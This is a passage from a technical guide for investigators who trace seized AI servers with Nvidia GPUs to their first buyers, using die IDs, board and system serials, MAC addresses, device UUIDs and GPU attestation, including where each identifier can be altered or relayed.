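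An H100 with 80 GB of memory has five active stacks, so an eight-GPU server contains 40 of these IDs. They are poor starting points for finding the server's buyer, because the memory maker sold the stacks to Nvidia. They are mainly useful for cross-checking a GPU's identity. If Nvidia recorded which stacks went into which package, any one of the five IDs would identify the GPU, and matching all five would make an error very unlikely.

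Intel and AMD server processors have a Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), a 64-bit number that operators use to track their hardware. Only privileged software can read it, and only after the server's firmware enables access. The firmware can also block access until the next restart. Intel guarantees that the number is unique only among processors of the same family, model and revision, so an investigator should record those details as well.

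The PPIN is useful because the processor reached the server by a different route from the GPUs. In the seized-server example, Nvidia's records lead to server maker A. If Intel's records show that it also sold the two processors to A, the two sets of records support each other. If Intel instead sold them to another server maker, somebody may have replaced the processors or assembled the server from parts. The mismatch could also be innocent, for example if A bought its processors from a distributor. Because processors sit in sockets and are easy to swap, a mismatch is better evidence about the machine's history than about the GPUs.

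Investigators can also combine the IDs of individual chips into "fingerprints" for circuit boards and complete systems, as SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* suggests. The fingerprint of a system with eight GPUs, 40 memory stacks and two processors would still be recognisable after a technician replaced one GPU.

### Ways to read an ID

The easiest way to read the PDI is through the driver. An investigator starts the server, makes sure Nvidia's driver is installed and runs nvidia-smi, which displays the PDI with each GPU's other details. Programs can request the same 64-bit value through the library described in Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026), or from Python with the function described in Nvidia's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_pdi*. The server must work well enough to load an operating system, and the investigator must be able to log in or start it from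 another disk.

Access can also depend on how the owner has configured the system. On DRIVE, a program can read the hashed ECID only if a setting allows it, and the file that holds the hash is accessible only while the system is starting up or shutting down.

Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware even when the main processors are off. It can often report details of the GPUs without an operating system, if the GPUs have power. These controllers commonly show serial numbers and UUIDs, but whether they also return a die ID depends on the firmware, so an investigator who wants the PDI should plan to use the driver.

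The test port gives more direct access. Most complex chips have one that follows IEEE 1149.1, a standard better known as JTAG. ASSET InterTech's *The IEEE 1149.1-2013 Standard for Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture* lists four pins, plus an optional fifth for resets. External equipment sends an instruction into the chip one bit at a time, and the chip connects the matching internal register to the output pin. The equipment then shifts the register's contents out the same way, as the IEEE working group for the standard explains.

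An older JTAG instruction, IDCODE, returns a permanent 32-bit code that is the same for every chip of a given type, like a part number. The 2013 revision of the JTAG standard added ECIDCODE, which returns the ID of the individual chip. Electronic Products & Technology (2017) reported that the revision also standardised the general format of these IDs and the languages for programming and reading them.

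ECIDCODE is optional, so a chip can comply with the standard without supporting it. The investigator also needs physical access to the test pins, power for the chip and a description file that lists its instructions and registers. Manufacturers can disable a chip's test ports before sale to protect the chip's secrets. For an Nvidia data centre GPU, the practical first step would be to ask Nvidia whether the port is open and what it returns.

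### Reading hardware that no longer works

Fuses keep their values without power, so a server that won't start still contains its die IDs. How hard they are to read depends on which part has failed.

If the problem is the server's power supply or motherboard, the investigator can move the GPU module to a working server and read the PDI there. If the module's circuit board has failed, a laboratory may be able to repair the board, or power the chip directly and use the test port. The laboratory could also move the package to a working board, but the heat needed to detach it could damage the chip or the memory.

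A die that no longer responds is much harder to read. Methods based on PUFs fail because they need the memory to power up. A laboratory could in theory see under a microscope which fuses are blown. *Die Identification by Optically Reading Selectively Blowable Fuse Elements* (Fucili, 2019) describes a chip that makes this easy because its fuse array, which the factory programs at wafer sort, remains visible to optical inspection. An ordinary GPU has no known equivalent. The laboratory would have to destroy the package to see the fuses, and it would need to know where they are and what each one means.

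The memory stacks are little help in identifying an accelerator whose GPU has failed. According to ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today*, HBM lacks the controller that a JTAG port normally has, so the chip next to it, which in an accelerator is the GPU, has to generate the test signals. A laboratory could try to reach the stack's contacts directly, but only by taking the package apart. The server's main processors are usually a better source, since a technician can put them in another machine and read the PPIN in a few minutes.

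### Turning the number into a buyer

Even a die ID with readable fields doesn't identify a customer. An investigator who decoded the example above would learn only that the die came from wafer 7 of lot A1B2C, at column 14 and row 22. As with a unique code on the package, only the manufacturer's records can link the die to the module the manufacturer sold. The sales record is likely to contain the module's serial number, so the link depends on someone having stored the die ID with that number, probably when testing the finished module.

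The links between a chip's identifiers are easy to lose. Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps In The IC Supply Chain* describes how chips gain new identifiers at different stages of their life, and how the data needed to connect them can quickly become unmanageable. The records may also be split among several companies, because a foundry, a packaging company and a contract manufacturer can all handle the same GPU before Nvidia sells it.

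Without these records, an outsider can only compare die IDs with each other, but a match can still be useful. If a cloud company logged the PDIs of its GPUs and one of those numbers later appears in a server in Shanghai, the match shows that the GPU was once in the company's data centre, whoever bought it first.

The manufacturer may also have recorded a different number from the one the investigator read. A factory database might contain the lot, wafer and coordinates, while the driver reports only the PDI. Formats also change. According to Nvidia's *NvSys Structure Changes*, the DRIVE function for the hashed ECID used to return four 32-bit values and now returns a single 512-bit structure. A log made with the old software may not match a reading from the new software. A trace request should therefore include every identifier the hardware reports and the name and version of the software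 that read it.

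## Which serial numbers do boards, servers and racks carry?

Board and server serials are more likely than die IDs to appear in sales records, but they are easier to lose. Anyone can peel off a label, and ordinary maintenance tools can overwrite many electronic copies. An eight-GPU server contains dozens of serials from several companies, on parts that technicians can replace separately.

Most of these serial numbers are recorded both on a label and in a memory chip or firmware table. Four kinds of storage matter most.

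| Storage | What it is | Serials in it |
|---|---|---|
| InfoROM | A small permanent memory on an Nvidia GPU's circuit board | GPU board |
| FRU memory | A memory chip that describes a field-replaceable unit, a part that technicians can swap on site | Motherboard or baseboard, chassis, complete server |
| SMBIOS tables | Tables that the server's start-up firmware gives to the operating system | Server, motherboard, chassis, memory modules |
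| SPD memory | A chip on each memory module that describes the module | Memory module |

### GPU modules

Nvidia prints a serial number and a bar code on each data centre GPU. On an H100 card the label is on the rear plate, near the bracket that fixes the card to the server, but Nvidia says the position varies between models. The label is harder to reach on a module in an eight-GPU server. In Dell's procedure for one such server, the technician loosens ten screws, slides out the GPU tray, removes its cover and then lifts a plastic cover off the GPU's heat sink.

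Investigators will usually find it easier to start with nvidia-smi, the monitoring program that also displays the PDI. Nvidia describes the serial number shown there as globally unique, immutable and identical to the one printed on the board, so an investigator can compare the two. If they differ, somebody may have moved the sticker, replaced the part that carries it or altered the stored number.

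According to Nvidia's *Device Queries*, which documents the software library behind nvidia-smi, the serial is available only on products with an InfoROM, so Nvidia presumably stores it there. Operators can use nvidia-smi to change a GPU's power limit or clock speed, but it has no listed option for changing the serial. Somebody with the right tools might still be able to change it, because Nvidia refers to the InfoROM's contents as an image "flashed on the board", and flash memory is normally rewritable.

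Nvidia's published examples of serials have 13 digits, and the sixth and seventh may give the year of manufacture. Those two digits are 22 in 0002622210000, from an H100 log dated August 2022, and 12 in 0324812019985, the serial of a Tesla K20Xm in the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*. Nvidia launched the K20Xm in 2012. In another example the digits are 19, although the listed production date is April 2021. That example gives a GPU and its baseboard the same serial, so its values are probably placeholders. The pattern could help an investigator notice an odd serial, but it isn't reliable enough to date a GPU.

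Each module on an HGX baseboard holds one GPU, so a server with eight GPUs should report eight different serials. Some older cards, such as the Tesla K80, have two GPUs on one board. Nvidia warns that GPUs on the same board may share a serial, so it now recommends that programs find a GPU by its UUID. A shared serial does little harm to a trace, because both GPUs left the factory on the same board, but an investigator who deletes what look like duplicate entries can undercount the GPUs. This could also happen with Blackwell racks, where one circuit board can hold two GPUs.

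Some consumer cards report no serial. Users in the same forum thread found that Nvidia's Tesla and Quadro cards reported one, while GeForce cards showed "N/A". One user pointed out that several other companies make GeForce cards, so Nvidia would have to coordinate their numbering to keep serials unique. A GeForce card can still have its manufacturer's serial on a sticker, so an investigator who sees "N/A" has to look at the card itself.

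The output of nvidia-smi contains several other numbers that look like identifiers.

| Field | What it refers to | Value for a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The GPU's board | High, because the same number is on the label |
| GPU UUID | The individual GPU | Useful for comparing logs, but not on any label |
| Board part number | The board's model | Shows which product to ask about |
| GPU part number | The chip's variant | Can be compared with the text on the package |
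| Board ID | A number that the driver assigns | None |
| GPU index | The GPU's place in the driver's list | None, and it can change after a restart |

The GPU part number could let an investigator check a chip without removing the heat sink. In another forum thread, *RTX 6000 Pro Server power limit of 450W instead of expected 600W*, a user's card has the GPU part number 2BB5-895-A1. Its last two parts have the same form as the end of the B200's package marking, GB100-886N-A1. If they also mean the same thing, an investigator could read the chip's configuration and die revision through software, then open only the modules where something seems wrong.

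The InfoROM also records some of the GPU's history, including a lifetime count of memory errors and, in its "black box" data, the total time the GPU has had a driver loaded. If a GPU sold as new has thousands of hours of driver time, this suggests that someone has already used it, though it doesn't identify that user.

Server makers' support logs can record these identifiers, so an old log can link a GPU to a particular server it has since left, just as a saved PDI can link it to a former location. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* tells support staff how to find a faulty card in a server with as many as ten. They take the card's serial from the nvidia-smi output and look for it in the video card section of the server's support log, which also shows the slot. The UUID works too, but Dell considers the serial easier to search for.

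### The GPU baseboard

The HGX baseboard has its own serial number, which many management controllers can report through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers over a network. But Nvidia warns that some servers have no management controller and that some controllers can't list GPU serials.

Nvidia's sample Redfish response for an A100 baseboard contains three records. The board record has a part number, a serial number and a production date. The product record has the same serial number, a different part number and the HGX product name. The chassis record is empty, which makes sense because the server maker supplies the chassis.

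The baseboard's serial could be more useful to Nvidia than the GPUs' serials. If Nvidia sold the baseboard and its eight modules as one product, the shipping record might list only the baseboard. Nvidia would then need a build record to match a GPU's serial to the baseboard's before it could find the buyer. An investigator should include all nine serials in the trace request.

The nine parts may have different first buyers if the server has been repaired. Lenovo's service instructions for one H100 server treat the GPUs and the baseboard as separate replaceable parts, and Dell's procedure allows a technician to replace a single H100.

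### Network cards

AI servers use fast network cards to exchange data with other servers, and these cards have identifiers that other equipment can read. The most familiar is the MAC address, a 48-bit number that identifies a network port and is written as six pairs of hexadecimal digits, such as 00:02:C9:A1:B2:C3.

The first three pairs of hexadecimal digits in a MAC address normally identify the manufacturer. The IEEE assigns each company one or more of these prefixes, and the company numbers its own ports with the remaining three pairs. One prefix covers about 16.8 million addresses. The prefix 00:02:C9, for example, belongs to Mellanox, a networking equipment maker that Nvidia bought in 2020. The IEEE also divides some prefixes among several small companies, so an investigator should look up the whole address in the IEEE's public register.

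The prefix identifies the maker of the network port, which is often not the maker of the server. A Mellanox address in a Gigabyte server is normal. Ports built into the motherboard are more helpful, because their addresses often have the motherboard maker's prefix. If somebody has removed every label, such an address may be the quickest way to find out which company to ask.

Nvidia's network cards are designed for Ethernet, InfiniBand (a network type common in AI clusters) or both. According to Nvidia's *Finding the GUID/MAC and Serial Number on the Adapter Card*, the label contains a serial number, a MAC address for Ethernet and a longer address, called a GUID, for InfiniBand. Cards that support both networks have both addresses, and Nvidia derives the MAC from the GUID, usually by removing two pairs of digits, 03 and 00, from the middle. The card in the example above would have the GUID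 00:02:C9:03:00:A1:B2:C3. An investigator with a photograph of a damaged label can use one address to fill in missing digits of the other.

The MAC address a port uses may differ from the one on its label. An operating system can replace the address temporarily, and administrators sometimes do this for legitimate reasons. Addresses they choose themselves should have 2, 6, A or E as the second digit to show that no manufacturer assigned them, but this rule is not enforced. Nvidia's firmware tools can also rewrite the addresses stored on a card. The label, the stored address and the address in use can therefore all differ, so an investigator should record all three.

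MAC addresses have an advantage over other identifiers because switches and address servers routinely log them. A data centre operator that never recorded its network cards' serial numbers may still have their MAC addresses in old network logs.

### Memory modules and drives

A memory module has a label and an SPD chip. The server reads the module's size and speed from the SPD chip at start-up. The chip also stores the module's manufacturer, factory, part number, serial number and date of manufacture, given as a year and week like the date code on a GPU package. The start-up firmware normally copies the serial number into the SMBIOS tables, so software can list every module's serial number without anyone opening the server.

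The standard SPD format has only four bytes for the serial, enough for about 4.3 billion values, and each manufacturer assigns its own serials. Two companies can use the same serial, and one company could repeat a serial at different factories or in different weeks, so an investigator should record the manufacturer, factory and date with the serial. Software can rewrite the data on an SPD chip unless the manufacturer or the motherboard has locked it.

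A drive's serial number is printed on its label and stored in its firmware. NVMe, the protocol that most server solid-state drives use, has a standard command for reading the serial number but none for changing it. Drives also report how many hours they have been switched on. If the last owner did not erase the drive, its files may identify the operator much more directly than any serial number.

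Memory modules and drives are weak starting points for tracing GPUs. Manufacturers sell them through their own channels, often to distributors, and a technician can swap them in minutes. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* has replacement procedures for both, as well as for network cards, power supplies, fans and the motherboard tray. Modules and drives are more useful when the server maker has a build record. If the record for a chassis lists 32 memory modules and 30 of them are still in the server, the chassis and its contents have probably stayed together.

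### The motherboard and its stored copies

The motherboard has its own serial number and usually also stores those of the chassis and the complete server. The management controller reads them from FRU memory, and the operating system reads copies from the SMBIOS tables.

*How to edit BMC FRU*, a customer guide from the Taiwanese server maker MiTAC, gives an example with chassis serial BB8562C00052, board serial HOEF3AN28001 and product serial THN0G01F0001. The product serial identifies the complete server, so it is the most likely to match a server maker's sales record. The chassis and board serials may match only a purchase of parts. If a system integrator buys the chassis and motherboard separately, each has its own first sale, and the product field may be blank or contain the integrator's number.

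Customers can rewrite the chassis, board and product serials. MiTAC recommends the free program ipmitool for correcting FRU data after corruption or changes. In reply to a customer who wants to change a serial, Supermicro gives the command for its own tool, IPMICFG, which can write all three serials, the manufacturing date and the asset tag.

Such tools have a legitimate use: when a technician replaces a faulty motherboard, the new one doesn't contain the server's serial number, so somebody has to enter it. Lenovo's *Update the Vital Product Data (VPD)* lists the machine type, serial number and system model as required after this repair, and the asset tag and system UUID as optional. One of Lenovo's tools accepts a new machine type and serial number only if both fields are blank, which makes it harder to overwrite an existing identity. Lenovo also gives a command for setting the serial number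 with a second tool, but doesn't mention that restriction. An old HP service guide hosted by ManualsOnline warns that the stored serial number should always match the sticker on the chassis and that only qualified staff should change it.

The system UUID in the SMBIOS tables refers to the whole server and is easy to confuse with a GPU's device UUID. Technicians can change the system UUID. When they replace a motherboard, Lenovo tells them to copy the old UUID to the new board if they still have it. A server can therefore keep its system UUID after its motherboard is replaced, or get a new UUID when nothing else about it has changed.

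Stored serials can also disappear by accident. One Supermicro customer unticked an option to preserve the SMBIOS data while updating a GPU server's start-up firmware, and found afterwards that the server's serial had become 123456789. Other fields can also be wrong, as in a readout that another customer sent to Supermicro, which gives the motherboard's manufacturing date as 1779. An obviously artificial value is a reason to look for the label, and doesn't by itself suggest that anyone wanted to hide the server's origin.

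The management controller normally has its own network port and MAC address. Because the controller is usually part of the motherboard, replacing the motherboard changes the address, even if the technician restores the server's serial number. If the server maker recorded the original address, a server with a different one has probably had its motherboard replaced.

### Chassis labels and service tags

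The label on the chassis is usually the easiest identifier to read, since it often needs no tools and no power. Dell calls its server identifier a service tag. It has seven letters and digits, and Dell also converts it into a longer decimal number, the express service code, for customers to enter by telephone. The conversion treats the tag as a number in base 36, as Nvidia's software does with a Tegra lot code. The invented tag AB12CD3 would have this express service code:

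10 × 36⁶ + 11 × 36⁵ + 1 × 36⁴ + 2 × 36³ + 12 × 36² + 13 × 36 + 3 = 22,434,740,247

If the label shows both the tag and the code, an investigator can check one against the other. Misreading the last character of the tag as 8, for example, would change the code to 22,434,740,252. Dell's PowerEdge servers keep a backup of the tag outside the motherboard, so a technician can restore it after replacing the board.

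Supermicro and Gigabyte use ordinary serial numbers for the same purpose. A Supermicro server can have separate serials for the chassis and the complete system, so it is important to record which label a number came from. Lenovo identifies a server by its serial number and machine type. According to Lenovo's *Parts list* for one of its GPU servers, entering the serial on the company's support site brings up a list of that server's parts.

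Some enclosures contain several servers, called nodes, in one tray. Lenovo tells technicians working on such a product to enter the node's serial number, not the tray's. An investigator who photographs only the outer label may therefore have a number that doesn't match the one software reports on any of the nodes.

Many owners add an asset tag, which is a sticker or stored number they use to track their equipment. Manufacturers' sales records are unlikely to contain it, but it can lead to a company that those records omit, because asset tags often include a company's name or follow a numbering system that its staff would recognise. In the seized-server example, an asset tag could point directly to the operator, C.

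### Racks

A rack also has its own serial number. According to Lenovo, its version of the GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell rack with 72 GPUs, contains 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and six or eight power shelves. Each compute tray is a removable server with four GPUs, so the serial number on the cabinet doesn't prove where a particular tray came from.

Each cable cartridge has a memory chip containing its serial number, part number, position and manufacturing date (Nvidia, 2025). The switch software can list the cartridges with a single command. In Nvidia's example, a cartridge has the serial number 1783224040338 but a manufacturing date of 0, so the date is evidently not always filled in. Standalone switches can be easier to identify. According to Nvidia, its SN6000 models have a pull-out tab on the front showing the serial number, part number and GUID.

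Blackwell GPUs can also report the serial of the chassis that contains them. The Nvidia library returns this 13-character serial together with the GPU's position, which includes a slot number that counts both compute and switch trays and a tray index that counts only compute trays. The two numbers can differ for the same tray, so an investigator comparing a reading with a rack's build record has to know which one the record uses.

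The chassis serial probably shows where a GPU is now, which may not be where it was first installed. Nvidia classes it as platform information, and nvidia-smi can report "incorrect chassis serial number" as a configuration fault in the links between GPUs. This suggests the number comes from the surrounding rack and would change if somebody moved the tray to another rack. It is blank for the RTX card in the forum thread, which isn't part of a rack system. To find out whether a tray is original, the manufacturer would have to compare the tray's own serial with the rack's build record.

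### Inventory of an eight-GPU server

The "rewritable" column below refers to the electronic copy, since anyone can replace a label.

| Identifier | Place | Printed or electronic | Rewritable? | Assigned by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die ID | GPU silicon | Electronic | No | GPU maker |
| GPU serial | Module label, InfoROM | Both | Not with nvidia-smi | Nvidia |
| GPU device UUID | Reported by the driver | Electronic | No, according to Nvidia | Nvidia |
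| GPU baseboard serial | Baseboard and its FRU memory | Usually both | Unclear | Nvidia |
| Network card serial | Card label and memory | Usually both | Depends on the card | Card maker |
| Network card MAC or GUID | Card label and firmware | Both | Yes, with firmware tools | Card maker |
| Memory module serial | Module label, SPD chip | Both | Yes, unless locked | Module maker |
| Drive serial | Drive label and firmware | Both | Not with standard NVMe commands | Drive maker |
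| Motherboard serial | Board label, FRU memory, SMBIOS | Both | Yes | Motherboard maker |
| Management controller MAC | Controller's memory, often a label | Usually both | Depends on the maker's tools | Motherboard or server maker |
| Chassis serial | Chassis label, FRU memory, SMBIOS | Both | Yes | Chassis or server maker |
| Server serial or service tag | Chassis label, FRU memory, SMBIOS | Both | Yes | Server maker |
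| System UUID | SMBIOS | Electronic | Yes | Server maker |
| Asset tag | Sticker, FRU memory, SMBIOS | Either or both | Yes | Usually the owner |

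## Can the identity that software reports be trusted?

How far an investigator can trust an electronic identifier depends on how it got from the hardware to them. Driver software can report it as a string of text, the server's management controller can read it separately, or the chip can sign a statement with a secret key.

| Type of answer | Route to the investigator | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
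| Driver string | Through the driver and operating system | Anyone with administrator rights on the server |
| Controller value | Through the management controller, usually over a network | Anyone who controls the controller, or can rewrite the memory it reads |
| Signed statement | Through either route, but other software only carries it | Someone who has the chip's secret key |

### Unsigned answers

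The monitoring program nvidia-smi gets most of its data from a separate software library, according to Nvidia's manual. Someone with administrator rights could replace that library with one that returns false values, which nvidia-smi would display as usual. Editing the output is even easier, because it is plain text. Nvidia calls the serial number assigned to a GPU "immutable", but a copy of that number in a log can still be changed.

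An investigator who has the server can avoid most of this risk by starting it from a clean disk with a driver obtained directly from Nvidia, so that the previous owner's operating system never runs. Altered firmware could still interfere, and a genuine driver will report a false board serial number if somebody has rewritten the memory that stores it.

The management controller provides a partial check, because it doesn't depend on the server's operating system. According to Nvidia, Dell's iDRAC9, HPE's iLO 5 and Lenovo's XCC controllers can show GPU serials on a web page. If the controller and the driver report different serials for the same GPU, somebody may have altered one of them, or the controller may be showing an old inventory. To make a false serial appear in both places, a forger would have to falsify both reports or change the stored number that both the controller and the driver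 read. But the owner also has administrator rights over the controller, and a screenshot of its web page is as easy to edit as a text file.

### How the device UUID is produced

The device UUID is the identifier most likely to appear in software logs. It consists of "GPU-" followed by 32 hexadecimal digits, which represent 128 bits. An identifier that begins with "MIG-" belongs to a partition of a GPU, so an investigator who finds one has to look elsewhere in the log for the GPU's own UUID.

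Programs often generate UUIDs at random, but a random UUID can't be used to trace hardware if it changes with every new installation. When developers discussed adding a UUID to AMD's Linux driver, AMD engineer Nieto (2021) objected to a random one because any application could generate a random number for itself. Nieto suggested treating the UUID like the driver's existing unique ID.

Nvidia appears to calculate its UUIDs from the hardware. With each driver release, Nvidia publishes the source code of its open kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the core of Linux. Its proprietary modules share the same underlying code. The calculation appears to be:

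UUID = hash(chip type, PDI)

The PDI is the GPU's own 64-bit identifier, and a hash of the same inputs always gives the same result.

If this is the formula, the UUID survives a reinstallation because the driver can calculate it again and doesn't need to have saved it. The UUID also stays the same when the GPU is moved to another server, since neither input depends on the server, the slot or the operating system. It would stay the same even if the GPU package were moved to a new circuit board.

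The formula is hard to reverse. Someone who had only a UUID and knew the chip type would have to try up to 2⁶⁴ PDIs, which would take about seven months at a trillion attempts per second. If Nvidia had a list of the PDIs of the GPUs it had made, it could calculate the UUID for each one and look for a match. An ordinary computer could do this for 10 million GPUs in seconds.

The UUID isn't on any label, and nobody can calculate it from the board serial, which doesn't appear to be one of its inputs. To match a UUID to a board serial, an investigator needs either a record that contains both, such as a saved nvidia-smi log, or a working GPU that can report both.

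### How attestation works

Attestation lets an investigator check a GPU's identity without trusting the software that reports it. Nvidia developed it for confidential computing, in which customers process private data on a cloud company's servers without giving the company access to the data. Like the investigator, these customers need to check a machine that somebody else controls.

The GPU signs data with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the mathematically related public key. For a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, the process has six main steps.

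1. Nvidia gives the GPU its key during manufacture. Each H100 has its own key pair. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes a key fused onto the GPU and a security component on the die that uses it to verify the GPU's identity.

2. Nvidia vouches for the public key with a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine device. The certificates form a chain. Nvidia (2023) lists a root certificate and two levels of intermediate certificates above those of individual devices. Each level vouches for the one below, so the investigator only has to obtain the root from a reliable source.

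3. The investigator's software generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU. The messages follow an industry standard called SPDM. Nvidia (2025) lists the standard's commands for its network devices, including one that fetches the certificates and another that requests measurements.

4. The GPU puts the nonce in a report, adds measurements of its firmware and settings, and signs the whole report. A recording of an earlier reply would fail, because it would contain an earlier nonce.

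5. The investigator's software follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root, checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It also compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of its driver and firmware.

6. The software asks Nvidia's server whether any certificate has lost its validity, for example because somebody has extracted the key. The server replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown", as Nvidia's *API Documentation* explains.

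The investigator can verify the report locally or send it to Nvidia's attestation service. The service makes the comparisons, checks the revocation server and returns a signed result, according to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and Nvidia.

A log in the forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100* shows software running several of these checks on an H100. The software validates the GPU's certificate chain, checks for revocation and confirms that the nonce matches. All three checks succeed, although the thread is about a failure to attest the server's main processor.

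The individual results are more useful for tracing than the overall verdict. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for the certificates, the signature, the nonce and the measurements. A GPU could fail the measurement comparison because of unexpected firmware while its certificate and signature were still valid. That failure would be a reason to examine the firmware, but it wouldn't show that another chip had signed the report.

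An attempt may also fail for reasons unrelated to the GPU. Intel offers a service that checks a server's processor and passes the GPU's report to Nvidia. Intel warns that if Nvidia's service is slow, the nonce may expire before the process finishes. The investigator should then try again with a new nonce.

### Preparing a seized server

Attestation takes considerably more work than running nvidia-smi. According to the person who recommended it to the buyer of second-hand H100s in *GPU authenticity*, the GPU has to be in confidential computing mode, and the server needs an Intel or AMD processor with matching security features. The investigator also has to install a hypervisor, which runs virtual machines, and set up a protected virtual machine that can use the GPU.

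If the seized server's processor is too old, the investigator can move the GPU module to a compatible server. The signed reply will be just as good, because the key moves with the chip. Before moving the module, the investigator should photograph the original installation and save every identifier, since the module's position is also evidence.

Turning on confidential computing mode also alters the hardware slightly, because the setting is stored in permanent memory on the GPU's board. The GPU must be reset for the setting to take effect. An investigator should save the driver's output and the controller's inventory before turning the mode on.

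Old firmware can be another obstacle. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* specify version 96.00.D9 or later for using a single H100 or H200 in confidential mode with that software release. The H100 in the forum log passed its checks with the older version 96.00.74, so an investigator may be able to use an older software release instead of updating the firmware on a piece of evidence.

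### What the certificate identifies

The certificate identifies a chip. Like other digital certificates, it has its own serial number, which is easy to confuse with the serial number of the GPU's board. Nvidia's revocation server looks up a certificate by the certificate's serial number and details of the issuer. This number would not normally appear on the GPU's label or a packing list.

The result of a successful attestation includes the hardware model and a "universal entity ID". Nvidia's documentation lists a UUID field in version 1.0 of the result, but not in 2.0 or 3.0. No version has a field for the board's serial number, the server, the buyer or the country. An investigator can use the result to establish that the chip is genuine and, by comparing certificates, to recognise it if it turns up again.

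Version 3.0 has an optional field that Nvidia describes as containing unique "physical data interfaces" from the GPU to the NVSwitch chips. If each switch has different values, GPUs on the same baseboard should report matching ones. An investigator could then confirm that eight GPUs shared a baseboard without relying on serials that somebody might have rewritten.

Like a die ID, a certificate can be traced to a buyer only if Nvidia recorded which module contains the chip. Nvidia's attestation documents describe how to verify a GPU but don't mention any link to shipping records. Nvidia could create one, but it isn't known to have done so.

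If the connection exists, a certificate would be an excellent starting point for a trace request, because the investigator could prove that it belonged to the seized chip. Otherwise, the trace would still depend on the board serial or the PDI. The investigator should therefore include the certificate and the signed report in the request, along with the other identifiers.

### Accelerators that cannot attest

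Nvidia recently added attestation to its accelerators. Nertney describes how the company's firmware protection developed over several generations, starting with the V100.

| Generation and example | Protection | Signed identity for the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Volta, V100 | Checks that firmware is authentic | No |
| Turing, T4 | Also encrypts firmware | No |
| Ampere, A100 | Also uses a separate controller to check firmware | Only as a proof of concept |
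| Hopper, H100 | Has a security component and identity key on the die | Yes |
| Blackwell, B200 | Supports confidential computing | Yes |

Ampere had an early form of the protocol, but a reply in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* calls it a proof of concept and says attestation was effectively limited to Hopper at the time. Intel's documentation now covers the B200 as well as the H100. Nvidia's release notes also include the H20 and H800, versions of Hopper that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

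The A100 is also under export controls, but an investigator who finds one has to rely on its unsigned identifiers and physical marks.

Some Nvidia devices have a separate security chip, called an external root of trust, with its own certificate chain. Management software can read those certificates through Redfish, according to Nvidia (2026). A signature from this chip would be harder to falsify than an ordinary serial number, but it would identify the security chip, not the GPU. To identify the GPU, an investigator would also have to show that the two had always been on the same board.

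### Relays, transplants and silence

A valid signature does not prove where the chip is. Suppose an inspector in Malaysia sends a nonce to a data centre operator to check that a server is still there. If the server had been moved to Shanghai, the operator could forward the nonce there and send back the GPU's reply. The signature would be genuine and the nonce would match. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia has separate location-tracking software, but that customers choose whether to install it.

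If the inspector asks for signed replies from eight GPUs, C could also send all eight requests to the same chip and return eight valid signatures. The inspector can catch this by comparing the certificates, because all eight would have the same public key. C could defeat that check by using eight real GPUs in another country.

An investigator who holds the server can prevent a relay by disconnecting the server from every network before sending the nonce. The investigator can then move the report to a separate computer for the revocation check, which needs an internet connection. Attesting one GPU at a time, with the other modules removed if the server allows it, also helps tie each signature to a known piece of hardware.

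Even then, the signature belongs to the chip, not the board around it. The reply in *GPU authenticity* describes removing an H100 from a server module and soldering it onto an ordinary plug-in card. If the card worked, it would pass attestation. That could explain why the buyer's cards reported the server version's device ID, though the thread doesn't establish that anyone had transplanted their chips. If a chip had been transplanted, its certificate could lead to the first buyer of the server module, while the sticker on the card could lead to somebody else.

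A GPU that has failed can't sign anything, and an owner can refuse to connect a working one. An inspector who receives seven replies from a server that should contain eight GPUs doesn't know whether the eighth is broken, in storage or in another country, and has to ask to see it.

Physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 weakened some attestation systems, so even a valid signature is strong evidence and not absolute proof.

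### What a screenshot or log can still establish

Someone with only a screenshot can't send a nonce, compare the serial with a label or check whether the software was genuine. The identifiers may still be useful, because some are almost impossible to guess. If Nvidia had made 10 million GPUs with UUIDs, a random 128-bit number would have about a 1 in 3 × 10³¹ chance of matching any of them. A UUID that matches Nvidia's records therefore almost certainly came from a real GPU, or from information about one.

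The 13-digit board serials are easier to guess. If 10 million GPUs had them, a random 13-digit number would match a real serial one time in a million. A forger could do much better than that, for example by changing the last digits of a known serial.

If the apparent formula is right, an investigator can also check a log that contains both the UUID and the PDI by calculating the UUID from the PDI and the chip type. A mismatch would suggest that somebody had edited one of the numbers or copied it incorrectly. A match wouldn't rule out forgery, since the code is public and a forger could do the same calculation.

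The more serious problem is that a log can contain correct identifiers but come from a different machine than claimed. Suppose a former employee of C saved the nvidia-smi output while the server was still in Malaysia, then presented it as a log from Shanghai. Every identifier would match the manufacturers' records, and the trace would correctly identify the server's first buyer, but the claim about Shanghai would be false. A date in the output wouldn't prove when the log was made, because nvidia-smi takes it from the system clock, which an administrator can change.

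If the source of the screenshot still has access to the server, the investigator can ask for better evidence. The investigator sends a new nonce, and the source runs the attestation software and returns the signed report. The report proves that the chip signed it after the investigator chose the nonce and before the report arrived. This shows that the source could reach a working GPU during that time, which an old log can't show, but it doesn't prove that the chip was in Shanghai.

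An investigator who has the server can resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. They know where the hardware is, can identify the physical module that produced each signature, and can compare the module's electronic serial with its label. An A100 produces no such signature, but the investigator can still start the server from a clean disk and read the identifiers again. If the server no longer works, the investigator can still read the labels and package marks, and an old log may contain the GPUs' UUIDs.

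## Which records connect an identifier to a buyer?

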